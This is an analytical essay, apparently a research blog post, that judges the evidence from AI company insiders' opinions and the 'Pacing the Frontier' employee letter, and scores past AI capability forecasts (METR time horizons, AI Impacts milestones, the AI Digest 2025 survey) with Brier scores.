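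SMARTmania compares the interviews with AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which 1,489 people estimated the chance of extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. Irving's estimate is therefore far higher than the typical published researcher's. Nanda's is at least as high, although a viewer who didn't know the survey results might take Nanda for an optimist.

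A viewer of the interviews can find out what Irving has worked on, listen to his reasons and hold him to his estimate later, which nobody can do with one of the survey's 1,489 answers. But giving a name doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should certainly be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. An anonymous respondent may have the same conflict, but it would be harder for readers to take into account.

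Nanda also said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If others think the same way, people who decide safety work inside a company is useless will quit, and interviews with current staff will miss them. Palisade included former employees, which partly reduces this bias.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of that day's list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the blogger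 Willison (2026).

The number of signatures is a minimum count of the employees who supported the statement. More than a thousand people were willing to support a particular text, most of them publicly. An anonymous poll can't show that willingness, but it can record disagreement. A letter records only support, so someone missing from the list may have opposed the statement, disliked its wording or never seen it.

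The list doesn't give the number of employees who could have signed, but 1,334 people answered Anthropic's staff poll two weeks later, so the company must have had at least about that many employees. Its 533 signatories on the first day were at most about 40% of the staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) called the signatories researchers in its headline, but the list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

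At some of these companies, employees who agreed with the letter had little reason to fear signing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the first names on the list, and OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some employees may even have felt that their managers expected them to sign.

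The letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which supported Anthropic in a dispute with the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, collected more than 450 signatures from employees of Google and OpenAI. About half of the signatories withheld their names, Engadget reports, compared with 24% for "Pacing the Frontier". This fits the idea that people use their names more readily when their leaders have already signed, but it is weak evidence because the letters had different subjects and drew on different companies. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" verified that every signatory was a current employee, including those who withheld their names publicly. This makes the count more reliable, but it also means that the unnamed signatures were confidential rather than anonymous.

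The interviews and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter aren't independent evidence of insider opinion, because some interviewees, including Nanda and Phuong, also signed the letter.

Neither source is much evidence of when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2029 could sign a request for tools to slow AI down "if necessary", and so could someone who expects it in 2050 and wants governments to prepare early. Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed, despite seriously disagreeing about the present. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, while Amodei continued to run the company.

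Resigning is a far greater sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is stronger evidence that someone means what they say. It is also rarer, and the people who do it are even less likely to be typical. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture. Yet according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he isn't especially worried about human extinction. His resignation is good evidence that he found the company's safety culture unacceptable, but it doesn't show when he expects AGI.

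## How accurate past forecasts have been

No AGI forecast in these surveys has yet been shown to be right or wrong in a way everyone would accept, so nobody can say which group predicts AGI best. But researchers, company staff and experienced forecasters have also predicted what AI would do within a year or a few years, and we can already check many of those forecasts.

A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error that LEAP uses to reward its panelists. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so people who average above 0.25 over many questions would have done better by answering 50% to all of them.

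A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose someone gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven of them happen. This person is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09 on seven questions and 0.49 on the other three, for an average of 0.21. Anyone who saw only one of the three 0.49 scores would think the forecaster was bad.

### METR's staff on their own measurements

In late 2025 Jurkovic, who had also polled METR's employees about AGI, asked them how far METR's 50% time horizon would rise by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average 68% chance that the best model's time horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. Jurkovic thought they might expect AGI slightly sooner than the rest of the staff.

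A time horizon measures what a model can do by how long the same work takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs a model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

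In the notation of METR (2026), the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. For *p* to be 80%, β(log h − log t) has to be about 1.39. With logarithms to base 2 and a *β* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

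A commenter under Jurkovic's post noted that the best published result was then 2 hours 42 minutes, and wondered why METR's staff expected so much. From there, the horizon would reach about 9 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, or about 22 hours if it doubled every four. The staff's two answers imply a median of slightly more than 20 hours, which is close to the faster trend.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. If this counts as passing 16 hours, the staff's score is (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10, which is good. (This is the score of their average forecast. The average of their individual scores is always at least as high. If half had said 48% and half 88%, it would have been 0.14.)

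It's doubtful that the May result counts. The staff forecast a horizon of more than 16 hours, but the result was "at least 16", which includes 16 itself. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR also warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had, and that was the range the staff had been asked to forecast. METR (2026) says that different conventions for timing humans could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, which is enough to turn 16 hours into less than 13 or into 20.

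The staff had anticipated this. Their forecasts applied only if METR was still reporting something comparable at the end of 2026, and on average they gave about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Jurkovic explained that METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a larger set of tasks. Jurkovic contributed to the update. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the best model has passed both 16 and 32 hours.

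That would make the staff's record look worse. Their 29% for passing 32 hours would score 0.50, and their average over both questions would be 0.30, slightly worse than answering 50% to both. They would have correctly expected fast progress but underestimated how fast. A strict judge might still void both questions, because the new set includes more open-ended tasks and may not be comparable with the old one.

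### The AI Impacts milestones

The AI Impacts surveys give a longer record, because they have asked since 2016 about narrower milestones as well as HLMI. Alexander (2023), in the *Asterisk* magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the forecasts for 32 of these milestones with what had happened by June 2023. The table sorts the milestones using the years he lists, and treats the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance as the forecast.

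| Result by June 2023 | 2016 forecasts | 2022 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Happened before the forecast year | 6 | 9 |
| Happened in the forecast year | 2 | 0 |
| Happened up to a year late | 3 | 0 |
| Had not happened although the forecast year had passed | 5 | 0 |
| Had not happened, and the forecast year had not passed | 16 | 23 |

The 2016 respondents did well. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019, and Alexander dates both achievements to those years. AI learned to write simple Python programs, transcribe accented speech and answer open-ended factual questions about four or five years sooner than they expected. It took longer than they expected with StarCraft, phone banking, folding laundry and the video game Angry Birds. Alexander counts six late milestones, although the years he lists show eight,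 but on either count the errors went in both directions. Angry Birds was the only task AI had not mastered by the date respondents were 90% sure it would.

The 2022 respondents appear to have done much worse. All nine milestones that AI had reached came sooner than they forecast, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Part of this contrast comes from the date of the check. The earliest of the 2022 forecasts was for 2024, so a check in June 2023 could find only early arrivals, even if the forecasts were balanced overall. The eight surprises are harder to explain, since 32 events with less than a 10% chance each should produce about three at most.

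Three of the nine milestones had already happened when AI Impacts sent out the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but respondents put that milestone in 2027. Perhaps they didn't know about it, or assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do and imagined a harder test. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met another five milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. These are serious misses, but they are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones, because a single product met all five milestones.

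Alexander also marks two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as done when he grades the 2016 forecasts but as not done when he grades the 2022 ones. If both were done, the 2022 respondents had 11 early milestones instead of 9, and if neither was, the 2016 respondents had 4 instead of 6.

Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. In the 2022 round, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so when Alexander wrote.

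Alexander suspects that many respondents turn their sense of how hard a task sounds into a number of years, regardless of the current year. Someone who thinks a task is "hard but not very hard" might say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. If AI first manages the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the reasoning was the same. The forecasts partly fit this explanation. If respondents had always given the same wait, the typical milestone date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, and it moved three.

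The respondents' HLMI forecasts didn't follow this pattern, since they gave nearly the same year in 2016 and 2022. So we can't use the milestones to judge directly how much to trust the HLMI date. But the milestones do show that several hundred experts can be well calibrated as a group in one survey and badly surprised in the next.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast AI developments in 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About 73% of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than the published researchers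 in the AI Impacts surveys.

The survey had 11 questions. Five asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real problems in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
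| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. The median forecaster was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too low on OSWorld, somewhat too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and much too low only on Cybench. FrontierMath was a little easier to forecast than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time people were answering.

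Some of those who underestimated Cybench scores thought companies might not publish a high score because it would draw attention to a model's hacking ability. Any forecast of a reported number depends on what gets reported as well as on the technology.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were in a particular area. The company dropped one area, persuasion, so that question had no answer. It raised its rating in the other three, for which the median forecasts had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26. The forecasters therefore did about as well as someone who answered 50% each time, although three questions are too few to tell skill from luck.

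The last two questions were about AI's effects on the wider world, and the forecasters missed both. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Some of the miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure for revenue. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that many forecasters considered fast would have given only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew 4.8 times. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within fifteen years underestimated its revenue for the next year.

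Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so an early HLMI date was not a reliable sign of a good or bad forecaster. The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion. Half of the respondents said 2030 or earlier and 90% said 2040 or earlier, so about four-fifths of the later group still expected HLMI by 2040. The comparison therefore can't show how well someone who expects HLMI in 2080 would have done.

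### Experts and experienced forecasters

It isn't obvious whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more for predicting AGI than superforecasters' skill at turning evidence into probabilities. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that those of experts looked much like those of non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put it 15 to 25 years in the future. Despite the similarity, the experts could have had better reasons for their dates.

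Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared users' forecasts with a simple formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on the AI questions, an advantage about 30% smaller. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or these particular AI questions may have been harder.

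The same users' forecasts for general AI were much less stable. On one of the site's main questions, the expected date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, went back up, and fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google described PaLM, a new language model. PaLM mostly confirmed that bigger models were better, which many forecasters already believed. If the date users gave in 2023 was about right, their date from three years earlier was 25 years too late.

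Superforecasters and subject experts can also make the same mistake. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work.

LEAP should eventually provide a better comparison, because its experts and superforecasters answer identical questions. One is the year by which AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks. Superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030. METR's November update may already be enough to check these forecasts. If the best model succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks, and at 80% of tasks one-fifth as long, AI reached the threshold in 2026 and both groups were too cautious, the experts more so. But the one-fifth ratio is an assumption. If success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer, the ratio is smaller and the forecasts could still be right.

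### Insiders who forecast under their own names

Many signed forecasts are too vague to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was clearly wrong if he meant all code worldwide, but if he meant the code at companies like his own, outsiders would need those companies' figures to check.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR, has a much clearer record. She came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she forecast the longest it would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low.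 METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after the previous record holder.

She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks persuaded her more. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that it estimated would take a person longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

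If the working week in METR's November update means about 40 hours, her January forecast was too low, though the result was just at the edge of her range, and her March correction was too high. The comparison is a little unfair because the year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks. She may have made both errors despite being one of the best forecasters of 2025 and working at METR, which takes the measurements.

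People also disagree about how accurate the *AI 2027* scenario has been. thezvi argues that METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of research tasks AI could do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right, because thezvi is talking about the speed of progress on tests and Naam about everyday work.

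The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now says that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That forecast at least includes a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, told readers that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Everyone will know by next May whether either has happened, but nobody will be able to score the forecast, because "a reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%. If neither happens, the Brier score would be 0.0025 for 5% and 0.16 for 40%.

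### Whether short-term skill carries over to AGI

Suppose two forecasters agree that the best model can do 40-hour tasks today and that this length doubles every four months. One thinks AGI must be able to do tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, which is two doublings and eight months away. The other thinks it must be able to do tasks that take ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, which is nine doublings and three years away. Both will make the same forecast for METR's next measurement and get the same score, so we can't use their scores to tell which of them is right about AGI.

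A third person could accept the same trend and still expect AGI decades from now, because success at well-defined tasks might be weak evidence that AI can do most jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI. Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. This kind of disagreement could explain why AI Digest respondents who gave early HLMI dates forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who gave late ones.

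OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence for the sceptical side of this argument. It estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's week-long tasks are a fair measure of what the best models can do in a test, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time is more than ten times shorter in OpenAI's daily work. The two figures come from different mixes of tasks and models, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but a gap this large is hard to explain by those differences alone.

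METR has long warned about this. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and the people it times have little background in them, so those people take longer than an employee who knows the project. For its November update, METR tested models on some work that requires judgment. The models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

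But the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months, so anyone who expected AI to improve on benchmarks but not on real work would also have been wrong.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length, which gives mild support for extending the recent trend. Nobody knows whether this continues for tasks that take a person months.

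Short-term accuracy still helps us judge longer-term forecasts. We have little reason to trust a date in the 2040s from a forecaster who repeatedly gets the next year wrong. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 also has to expect dramatic changes in 2027, which others can check for. For more distant AGI dates, a good short-term record mostly shows that the forecaster reasons carefully and follows the evidence.

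### Anonymous insiders against outsiders

If inside knowledge helps, company staff should forecast more accurately than outsiders on the same questions, at least over the next year or two. Hardly any data exist to test this. The closest available is the METR staff poll, because users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, predicted the same measurement. At one point, Manifold's market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the chance of passing 16 hours at 71% and the chance of passing 32 hours at 23%. The METR staff had said 68% and 29%. The table gives each group's average Brier score over the two questions.

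| Best horizon by the end of 2026 | METR staff | Manifold users |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours or less | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| More than 16 hours but not more than 32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| More than 32 hours | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The staff come out barely ahead if the November update counts as passing 32 hours, and barely behind if only the May result counts. The comparison is also unfair, because anyone could read the staff's answers in the comments under the market before betting. Outsiders who copied those answers would do about as well as the staff, which would hide any advantage from inside knowledge.

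METR's staff were also unusual insiders for this question. They knew how METR planned to extend its tasks, which helps in predicting whether it would publish a number at all, but they didn't necessarily know what OpenAI or Anthropic would release next. An employee training the next model would know more about upcoming releases and less about METR's plans.

A proper test would put the same questions to frontier company staff and to outsiders, before either group saw the other's answers, and identify each person by a lasting code. It would also need many questions. Suppose insiders' Brier scores are better by 0.05 on average, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The standard error of the average difference over *n* questions is then 0.2/√n, so it would take 64 questions for the insiders' advantage to be twice the standard error. Those questions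 would have to be fairly unrelated, which is difficult in a field where one release, such as ChatGPT, can settle several of them.
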